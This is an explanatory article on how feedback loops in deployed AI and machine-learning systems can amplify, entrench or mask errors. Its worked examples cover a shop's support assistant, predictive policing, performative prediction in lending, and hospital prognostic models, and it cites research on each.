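# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems and how they can amplify errors

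## What a feedback loop is and when it amplifies an error

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output changes its own later input, parameters or rules. A thermostat is the usual example. The heater warms the room, which changes the thermostat's reading, and the new reading switches the heater off. Deployed AI systems also have feedback loops, because the companies that run them record what the systems do and use those records to change them. For example, a customer's complaint can become training data a month later.

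Most of these loops exist to improve the system, and they often do, but they can also feed its mistakes back into it. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, the web page of a research project on the subject, lists amplified errors, entrenched bias and degraded safety among the possible harms, but also notes that control systems depend on feedback for their stability. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decision-making and concludes that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a system's biases. The outcome depends largely on how strongly and how quickly the loop returns an error.

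### Where the idea comes from

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described feedback as a way of making a motion follow a pattern. The difference between the pattern and the actual motion becomes a new input, which brings the motion closer to the pattern. In a ship's steering engine, for example, if friction holds the tiller back, the valves admit more steam on one side, and the engine pushes harder until the tiller reaches the angle set by the wheel. Wiener also wrote that if the loop has some delay and the correction is "too brusque", the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism breaks down in wild oscillation.

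Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a loop that runs through people's beliefs. In his invented example, a rumour that a solvent bank was insolvent led depositors to withdraw their money, which ruined the bank. The false rumour had become true, and those who believed it could cite the bank's failure as proof that they had been right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error". He thought the pattern was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the path of Halley's comet doesn't change it. Computer scientists now study a closely related effect called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. When a model is retrained, a false record can change it even if nobody believes the record, so this loop doesn't need the human belief that Merton's required.

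*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) brought the subject to working software engineers. Drawing on experience at Google, the paper observes that live machine-learning systems often end up influencing their own behaviour. In what it calls a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. A change to either program alters what visitors click, and those clicks alter the other program. Two investment firms' trading models can influence each other in the same way, even if the firms share no code. The paper describes hidden loops as harder to analyse than direct ones, and any loop as harder to detect when it works slowly.

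### Model, code and people

The model is a small part of a deployed AI system. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. The system can be divided into three layers. The first is the model, whose parameters come from training. The second is the code around the model, which fetches documents, stores records, filters inputs and outputs, and decides which component handles which question. The third is the people who run and use the system, along with their habits and written instructions. Feedback can change any of these layers through a handful of records and tools.

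| Record or tool | What it is | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The stored record of what a system received, what it did and what response followed | Any layer, depending on who or what reads it |
| Label | The recorded answer or outcome against which developers train or test a model | The model |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data | The model |
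| Reward signal | A score for a model's output in training, which makes similar outputs more or less likely | The model |
| Classifier | A model that sorts inputs or outputs into classes, such as allowed and blocked | The code's decisions about what passes; the model, if it also selects training data |
| Monitor | A person, program or model that watches a system's behaviour and flags problems | The code and people's habits |
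| Audit | A periodic examination of a system against some standard | People's procedures, and any layer that they then repair |
| Playbook | A written set of procedures or lessons that people or AI agents follow and revise | People's habits, and the behaviour of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with tools) |

A single trace can pass through all three layers. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions from more than 30,000 employees of the chip company NVIDIA. For each answer, the code stores the question, the documents it retrieved, the prompts, the time taken and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the first three months after release, users gave 495 thumbs-down. Staff traced 26 of these to the router, which sends each question to a specialist component. For example, the router had sent a question about vacation days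 in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In response to these errors, the team fine-tuned a smaller model to do the routing.

### One wrong answer on its way round

In this invented example, the same mechanism carries an error. An online shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30, but one web page still gives the old figure. The shop's support assistant, which runs on a language model, finds that page and wrongly tells a customer that it is too late to return a pair of shoes. The customer gives up and closes the chat. Because the customer didn't ask for more help, the code marks the conversation as resolved.

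At the end of the month, the developers fine-tune the model on resolved conversations, reasonably assuming that these went well. They include the 14-day answer, which the new model is more likely to give, sometimes even when the search finds the right page. Meanwhile, another program drafts handbook entries from resolved cases, and "returns: 14 days" goes into the staff handbook. Human staff now give the wrong answer too. Their chats are also logged, and next month's training set contains more copies of the mistake than this month's.

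Real products have counterparts to each piece of this. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page of the software company Intercom, explains that a customer who leaves after an answer from the company's AI agent without asking for more help counts as an "assumed resolution", even if the customer was frustrated. Intercom charges for these resolutions but cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation, and the agent hands over to a person when it detects frustration. This is a billing rule, not a training label, but a developer looking for examples of successful conversations could easily use it as one. Microsoft documents a preview product that writes knowledge articles from resolved support cases. The company using it can have staff review the drafts or let the software publish them automatically to staff and to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

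The wrong answer might be corrected on its way through the loop. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the lodging company Airbnb that used live support work to retrain the AI, then returned it to service. This loop mostly corrected errors. Forty support staff compared pairs of suggested answers, recorded which they adopted and why, and flagged missing knowledge. Human reviewers and a language model checked these annotations, and a filter discarded 34.5% of the examples before the team trained the answer-writing model. After more than 5,000 cases, the score for response correctness had risen from 0.851 to 0.882, and the share of relevant documents that the search found had risen from 0.634 to 0.708. The study was short, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot rule out slower damage. Intercom also offers a tool that compares failed AI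 answers with successful human replies to similar questions and suggests edits to the knowledge base. That would repair the shop's old web page only if somebody had recorded the answer as a failure, which nobody did in the story.

### Gain and delay

Reinforcing feedback pushes an error further in the same direction, while corrective feedback pushes against it. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which is confusing here because positive feedback is often the harmful kind. A loop's gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies an error, and its delay is the time one trip takes.

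A gain is usually the product of several smaller steps. Suppose the shop's support service gives 100 wrong answers in a month. Eighty are marked as resolved, the developers sample 20 of those for training, and each of the 20 leads to three wrong answers the next month that would otherwise have been right. That makes 60, a gain of 0.6. Suppose the same 100 also lead staff who follow the handbook to give another 50 wrong answers, a gain of 0.5. If both routes operate, the total gain is 1.1.

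Let e(t) be the error after t rounds, in percentage points of all answers. Let g be the gain and b the fresh error that enters each round from outside the loop, here from the old web page. Then

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b

If the error starts at zero and b = 2 points, it rises to 2 and stays there without a loop. With the handbook route alone (g = 0.5), it goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and settles at 4. For any gain between 0 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − g), so the training route alone (g = 0.6) would bring it to 5. With both routes (g = 1.1), it goes 2, 4.2, 6.6, reaches about 32 after ten rounds and keeps growing. Inspecting the layers separately can therefore miss the problem, because each route is stable by itself and a team that looked only at its own would find a modest, steady error.

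A gain above 1 also means that the error keeps growing after its original cause is fixed. If the shop corrects the old page, b falls to zero. The error then shrinks from 4 points to 2 and then 1 with g = 0.5, but grows from 32 points to 35 and then 39 with g = 1.1.

How fast a loop can amplify an error depends partly on how long each round takes. Before its new loop, Airbnb needed three months to update its models, so ten rounds would have taken two and a half years. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a much faster loop at Cursor, a maker of programming software. Users' responses become reward signals for a coding model, and a new version can go out every five hours, so ten rounds can take about two days. For its autocompletion model, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2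 hours. Shorter rounds let an error grow faster, but they also let developers correct it sooner. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues found that a flaw in their reward signal was training the coding model to make fewer and fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

The equation holds only within limits. With g = 1.1, it predicts an error above 100% of answers in the nineteenth round. The gain would have fallen long before then, because fewer right answers would remain to displace and customers would have started to complain. A single number can also hide one error shrinking while another grows. When Zhao and colleagues trained on their staff's stronger preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. *RAudit* (2026), which applies control theory to checking language models' reasoning, notes that agents built on such models are not linear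 time-invariant systems, meaning systems that respond in proportion to their input and in the same way at all times. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes the field's central open problem as bounding the model's error and using that bound to prove stability. The equation is still a fair guide to whether a small error will grow over a few rounds, though a poor guide to where the growth will end.

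### Corrections that make things worse

A loop that people build to remove errors can amplify them too. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses too many refund requests, 10 points more than it should, and each round the team applies a fix that removes k times the measured error. Then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

With k = 1, the fix removes the whole error. With k = 1.5, the error goes from 10 to −5, then 2.5, then −1.25, so the assistant becomes too generous, then slightly too strict, and settles. With k = 2.2, the error goes from 10 to −12, then 14.4, then −17.3. The gain is now −1.2, so the error changes direction every round because the gain is negative, and the swings grow because its size is above 1.

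Delay makes this much easier to get wrong. If each fix relies on the measurement from one round earlier, the error no longer settles at k = 1.5. It stays at 10 for a round while the team waits for its figures, then goes to −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25. With a delay of one round, any k above 1 produces growing swings. Steam engines had a related problem in the early nineteenth century. Bissell, in a history of automatic control, recounts that the engines' governors responded slowly to changes in load, and that friction in the mechanism could make them oscillate, which engineers called "hunting".

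Language models can show something similar when they revise their own answers. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, tested different ways of asking GPT-4 to correct its answers on 440 reasoning tasks. With a generic request to reconsider, the estimated severity of the error rose after a correction in 22.7% of tasks, and in 14.5% the answer switched to another and back again. Accuracy was still slightly higher than with no correction, 61.2% against 58.4%. Wu and colleagues then built a version that diagnosed the type of error, stopped when revisions no longer helped, and returned to the earlier draft when a revision looked worse. It cut the two rates to 8.2% and 3.6% and reached 79.8% accuracy. The severity scores came partly from the model's own judgement, so some of the worsening may not be real, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The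 benefit of the stopping rule is easier to believe, because removing it raised the rate of worsening from 8.2% to 17.5%.

This assumes the team can measure the error. Shukla and colleagues found that few of NVIDIA's employees left ratings, that dissatisfied users were more likely to do so, and that users sometimes blamed the wrong cause in their comments. A fix proportional to such a measurement may be several times too large or too small, or may be applied to the wrong component.

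### Amplification, entrenchment and masking

A loop amplifies an error when the error grows with each trip round, which requires a gain whose size is above 1. An error is entrenched when it has stopped growing but the loop keeps it in place. Suppose the shop's wrong answer has spread as far as it can, to nearly every question about returns, and somebody then corrects the old web page. The handbook and the training examples still reproduce the 14-day answer every month, with about one new copy for each old one, so the gain is close to 1 and the error will not fade on its own. Merton held that the circle breaks only when people abandon the original definition of the situation. For the shop, that means finding the 14-day answer in the handbook and the training data and removing it. In a milder form of entrenchment, the loop sustains only part of the error. In the case that settled at 4 points,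 2 points are new each round and the loop carries over the other 2 from the round before.

A loop masks an error when it makes the error harder to see without making it smaller. Suppose the developers test each new model on a sample of resolved conversations. The label for the returns question is now "14 days", so a model passes if it gives that wrong answer and fails if it gives the right one. Customers may be getting wrong answers in 32% of cases while the measured error on that question is zero. No correction follows, because k times zero is zero however large k is. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) derives a formal version of this for a system that developers retrain repeatedly. In a positive feedback loop, the residuals (the gaps between predictions and recorded outcomes) tend towards zero, which looks like rising accuracy on a dashboard. Goodhart's law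 describes a related failure, in which a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

Masking can accompany either of the other effects and makes them more dangerous. When people can see an error growing, they complain, which lowers the gain. Without those complaints, a masked error can keep growing until something outside the records limits it.

### Errors that grow or persist without a loop

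Many errors persist or get worse without feedback. The test for feedback is whether cutting the path from the system's output back to the system would change later errors. If it would not, g is zero and the errors have another cause.

A bug that merely repeats is a constant b in the equation. Each repetition adds to the total harm, but the error rate stays the same. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. A faulty program can cause losses that large simply because it runs fast.

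Drift in the outside world is easier to mistake for amplification, because the error rate does climb as the world changes and the model stays the same. Zhao and colleagues cite a test on daily news in which models that nobody updated lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy within a few years. In the equation, b rises while g stays at zero. The usual fix is to add a corrective loop by training the model on fresh data.

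In a one-way chain, an error grows from step to step within a single task. NVIDIA's assistant once expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", when RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services. The later steps then worked from the wrong question, so even a perfect search would have fetched the wrong documents. But the error doesn't carry over to the next user's question. Pagan and colleagues call this a series interconnection, which leaves the system an open loop, and distinguish it from a feedback interconnection, which closes the loop.

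Retraining does not always create a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues point out that if new cases enter the training data regardless of what the system decided, the system has memory but no feedback through its training data. For example, a shop avoids this feedback if it retrains its assistant on questions that staff answered without seeing the assistant's suggestions, as long as the staff do not work from a handbook that the assistant helped to write. Retraining on conversations that the assistant closed would create a loop.

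## When a system's decisions shape the records it learns from

A system's decisions can affect the records it learns from in two ways that need different fixes. They can determine which cases anyone observes (selective records, which researchers often call selective labels), or they can change how a case turns out (performative prediction).

Lending has both problems. A bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its records are accurate but don't represent everyone who applies. If the bank lends at a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, it sees the result, but the high rate has made a default more likely. An analyst can correct for the rejected applicants as long as the bank sometimes lends to people like them. But loans at the high rate won't show how the same borrowers would have managed at a lower one, no matter how many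 the bank makes.

### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing is a well-studied case of a system shaping the records it learns from. A police department uses software to forecast where crime will occur, sends patrols there, and adds what they find to the data for the next forecast. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues distinguish incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report. In their model, only the discovered incidents depend on where the software sent the officers.

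Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, and a patrol in either finds an incident every two days on average. By chance, the first records show 12 incidents in North and 10 in South. The police have one patrol and always send it to the district with the higher count. It goes to North every day, because South's count can't rise without a patrol there. After 100 days the counts are about 62 and 10, and after 1,000 days they are about 512 and 10. By then, North's share of recorded crime has risen from 55% to 98%, although the two districts still have equal crime.

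Sending patrols in proportion to the counts seems fairer. Ensign and colleagues model this rule with an urn, here holding 12 red balls for North and 10 black ones for South. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. North's expected share after the next incident is

(12/22)·(13/23) + (10/22)·(12/23) = 12/22

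which is the share it already had. On average the initial error neither grows nor shrinks, so the gain is exactly 1 and the loop entrenches the chance split. Any single run wanders for a while and then settles at a share drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. With 12 and 10, the final share typically lies about 10 percentage points from where it began, and in about a third of runs South ends up with more patrols than North. The police learn nothing about crime from the final split. If the first counts had been 1,200 and 1,000, the share would typically move by only 1 point, so a long record entrenches the error more firmly. Had the police chosen the district with a fair coin each day, the new records would have approached an even split.

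The proportional rule also produces runaway feedback if crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues show that with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second district. New records depend on both the patrols and the crime rate, so the second district's share is always a little higher in new records than in old ones. The shift is very slow, though. If the districts start with equal counts and chance is ignored, the first district's records must grow about a thousandfold before the second district has twice as many. Software that discards old records drifts faster, because recent incidents make up more of its data.

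Crime reports from residents weaken the loop considerably. Suppose reported and discovered incidents count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives the district with a 10% crime rate 46.4% of patrols in the long run, slightly below its fair share of 47.6%. Without the reports, it would end up with no patrols. A small error remains, but it no longer grows. This result depends heavily on the assumption about residents, who may report crime more readily in some districts than in others.

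To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard some records. The more often patrols visit a district, the larger the share of its discovered incidents the police drop. Suppose North gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and South gets 100, and one patrol in ten finds an incident in either place. The records show 90 incidents in North and 10 in South. If the police drop 90% of North's incidents and 10% of South's, they keep nine from each, which correctly shows equal crime. Weighting records instead of dropping them can achieve the same thing. Neither method works if South gets no patrols, because it then has no records. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If they search people more readily in North, the corrected records keep that bias.

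Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data from Oakland, California. The district with the most past incidents had 609, and the next had 379, but estimates of drug use implied that the first district should get only 56.7% of the patrols. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, the uncorrected urn model moved towards sending every patrol to that district, while the corrected one approached the right share. They also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial program in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area. The patrol shares varied widely between runs without the correction, while with it they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right value.

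### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records and compared its forecasts with survey-based estimates of drug use. According to an American Mathematical Society column, the forecasts would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity was already in the police records, so it didn't require a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would increase recorded crime in the targeted areas. As Ensign and colleagues recount, the forecasts moved further from the estimated crime rates and kept targeting the same neighbourhoods.

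PredPol's spokesman, MacDonald, objected in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company left drug offences out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports. But a drug offence rarely has a victim who calls the police, so even a crime report often begins with an officer, whereas a burglary report usually begins with the victim.

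*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a field trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, using crimes the public had reported.

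Over 510 test days, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested between days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when human analysts did. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. The Markup (2021) describes this as research by PredPol's founders and summarizes their point as the software being no worse than human analysts. Brantingham and colleagues note that they had no data on stops and searches, and that the trial could not show whether the arrests were biased under both methods.

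These results are compatible. The Oakland simulation shows how a loop can arise when officers' own discoveries feed the forecasts, but it can't show how often a real department worked that way. The Los Angeles trial is good evidence that the algorithm's maps did not noticeably change who was arrested on a given day, but weak evidence about feedback, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions. If the algorithm's patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion would have affected both sides of the comparison, because the analysts used those records too. To measure the loop's gain, researchers would need to assign whole divisions to one method and wait for their records to diverge. The trial did find one part of a possible loop, the extra arrests in the boxes, but the algorithm's inputs were mostly crimes that victims reported. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism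 may be warranted if a department forecasts from arrests or from crimes that officers enforce at their discretion.

A simulation using real crime data from Baltimore suggests that the strength of such a loop may vary over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that inequality of treatment grew in most scenarios, unless a change in the crime data moved police attention to other neighbourhoods. Amplification could then subside and later intensify again. The simulation is more realistic than a two-colour urn model, but it covered a limited period because the effects of feedback would have been hard to separate from changes in crime over a longer one.

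### When a prediction changes the outcome

Patrols can also prevent crime, in which case the forecast changes the thing it forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such effects. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a case z, meaning a score for how wrong its prediction is. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

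PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. In repeated retraining, developers use a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to them and start again:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

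Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition for this process to settle down. It uses three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most ε·d. The theorem measures this in earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
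- β, the smoothness, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly.

If two models differ by d before retraining, they differ by at most (εβ/γ)·d afterwards, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the size of the loop's gain. If ε is below γ/β, this limit is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. For example, suppose a traffic app predicts a jam on a road, so drivers avoid it and the road stays clear. The retrained app predicts a clear road, drivers fill it, and the next version predicts a jam again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of this kind, in which the model alternates between 1 and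 0 forever.

### A stable model that raises defaults

The simplest case has one parameter. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of very risky customers. If it charged everyone the same rate, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default, which is μ = 10 percentage points above and below one half. Let θ be the gap from one half that the lender's model predicts. The lender charges the riskier group more and the safer group less, so each point of predicted gap adds ε = 0.3 points to the real one. Retraining then gives

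θ′ = μ + εθ

This has the same form as the equation for the shop's wrong answers, with a gain of 0.3. A lender that first predicts no gap finds a gap of 10 points, then 13, then 13.9. The prediction settles at the fixed point μ/(1 − ε), or 14.3 points.

At that point the model predicts that 64.3% of the riskier group will default, and 64.3% do. The loop has amplified the original difference, since 4.3 of every 100 customers in that group default only because of the higher rate. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error and so would miss this effect.

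The stable model is not the most accurate one by the lender's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues use an equivalent example, a biased coin, to show that the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 25 points for the lender. The optimal model predicts a default rate of 75% for the riskier group, but the actual rate is 67.5%, so it is wrong by 7.5 points. It also makes the two groups more different, and therefore easier to predict, so its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions stable and optimal models lie close together, within a distance that shrinks with ε. That result is reassuring about prediction error but gives little reassurance about customers, because in this example the model with the lower loss causes more defaults in the riskier group.

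The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out lasting effects such as a customer's debts from an earlier loan. It requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the theory so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The evidence from real deployments is less developed than the theory. One example is Zillow, a property website that publishes house price estimates. Adam, Chang and colleagues, whose hospital study appears below, cite an analysis by Malik (2020) which found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, especially by raising prices when the estimates were too high.

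*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, such as the lender's, from self-negating ones, in which people act to prevent the predicted outcome. In the one-parameter case, a self-negating loop has a negative ε. With ε = −0.5, the lender's predicted gap would go from 10 points to 5, then 7.5, then 6.25, and settle at 6.7.

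### When a hospital warning works

Hospital alerts are supposed to help prevent the events they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that forecasts a fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if these work, the pressure never falls. The record then looks the same as that of a patient who was never at risk, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

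Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms would suffer this fall without early treatment, and treatment cuts the number to 20. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. If the developers retrain the model on only the latest year's records, it predicts a risk of 20% for these patients and the alerts stop. The next year, 60 of every 100 suffer the fall, and the alerts resume once the model is retrained on that year's records. Training on all past years would only slow this cycle. After one untreated year and three treated ones, the average would be 30%, and the alerts would stop in the fifth year.

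The same alert can also affect which infections get recorded. If it prompts doctors to test for infection, they will find more infections in the patients it flags, while some other patients' infections go unrecorded and those patients enter the training data as healthy. Extra testing makes the flagged patients look sicker in the records, and successful treatment makes them look healthier. The two errors may partly cancel, but the hospital can't assume they do.

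Other hospital predictions are self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Its model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant. Such patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive it.

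Some patients who die after a model predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes such cases, where the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about, from those where it changes the outcome itself. A developer can't tell the two apart from the outcome alone. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. Those patients are useful evidence, but they may be unusual in other ways, since their doctors had some reason to disagree with the model.

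### How fast false alarms spoil a model

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated the self-fulfilling case over about two decades of updates. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours, using about 31,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They first trained each model on the three earliest years, then updated it on one year's data at a time and tested it on the next year's. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed that patient's label to "died" before the next update. This represents a hospital in which every false alarm leads doctors to stop curative treatment and the patient then dies.

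The false-positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model wrongly flagged, mattered a great deal. Adam and colleagues first set the alarm threshold by the common method of maximising the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. This gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold lowered it to 9%, and those models performed better on average after 2002 because fewer false deaths entered the records. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die, a 9% rate adds 81 false deaths to the records. A 19% rate adds 171, so 63% of the recorded deaths are false.

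With a false-positive rate of 20%, logistic regression, a simple model, deteriorated much less than neural networks with more layers, which can fit false labels more closely. Updating more often made no significant difference when the developers kept all the old data, but it did more damage when they trained only on recent data, because false labels soon made up a larger share of the training data.

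Human correction helped more than the reduction in false labels alone would explain. Adam and colleagues compared two models that began with about the same number of false labels. One had a 20% false-positive rate, but people corrected half of its errors before they became labels, and the other had a 10% rate and no corrections. The corrected model deteriorated less, probably because random corrections also remove some of a model's most confident mistakes, while a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones. Finding false labels afterwards was harder, and on a set of credit data none of the three detection methods did better than chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy was a crude one, leaving every case the model had flagged out of the next update.

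The simulation assumes the worst case, since real doctors ignore many alarms and patients often survive a wrong prediction. It shows that the mechanism can ruin a model, but not how quickly this happens in a working hospital. The measurement problem applies more generally. False labels mask the damage, so the model's performance can seem stable or even seem to improve. The usual check before launch, called a silent trial, cannot reveal the problem because doctors never see the model's predictions, so the predictions can't change any outcomes.

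Studies that retrain models on historical data have the same limitation. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six years of past data, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who was admitted above a random patient who was not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that fresh data help when the outside world changes. But the model never influenced an admission, so the study could not detect feedback.

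### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A prediction can cause harm through a loop even if nobody retrains the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients who are likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them poor predictions and they lose the treatment. But these patients benefit most from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

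Suppose that equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumours, and that with treatment, 70% of those with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without treatment, survival with fast tumours falls to 30%. Once the hospital adopts the model, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better. In their own numerical experiments, which did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

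A higher AUC does not always indicate harm, either. It depends on whom the hospital treated before and on whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, there are four combinations:

| Outcome the model predicts, and who now gets treatment | Whom the hospital treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
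| Good outcome, such as survival; patients with good predictions | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good outcome; patients with good predictions | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome, such as a heart attack; high-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; high-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table applies when the model divides patients into two groups that the hospital previously treated alike. The successful sepsis alert belongs in the last row. It prompts treatment for high-risk patients, which brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's and so lowers the AUC. A hospital that withdrew the alert because its AUC fell would be removing a tool that helped patients.

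Calibration measures how closely predicted rates match actual rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, it has not usefully changed those decisions. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment neither helped nor harmed. If the model had changed a treatment that affected outcomes, those outcomes would have moved away from its predictions.

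In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would expose the problem at first, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. If the hospital then retrains the model, it will correctly predict 30%, and the check will no longer show a gap. Even before retraining, other changes in the hospital could explain a gap between predictions and outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and others cannot, and researchers compare how their patients fare.

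Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend such trials but point out that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. As an alternative, they suggest prediction under intervention, in which the model estimates a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. For the sepsis patients, it would predict a 60% risk without early treatment and 20% with it, so a good result after treatment would no longer count as a false alarm. To estimate both risks, the developers need data from a randomised trial, or records that include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

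### Five places where a decision can feed back

Selective records and performative prediction are broad categories of feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues use narrower ones, based on which part of the decision-making process a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | People with foreign accents stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them |
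| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles change a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements that describe a person | A loan changes the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender sees repayments only from people to whom it lent |
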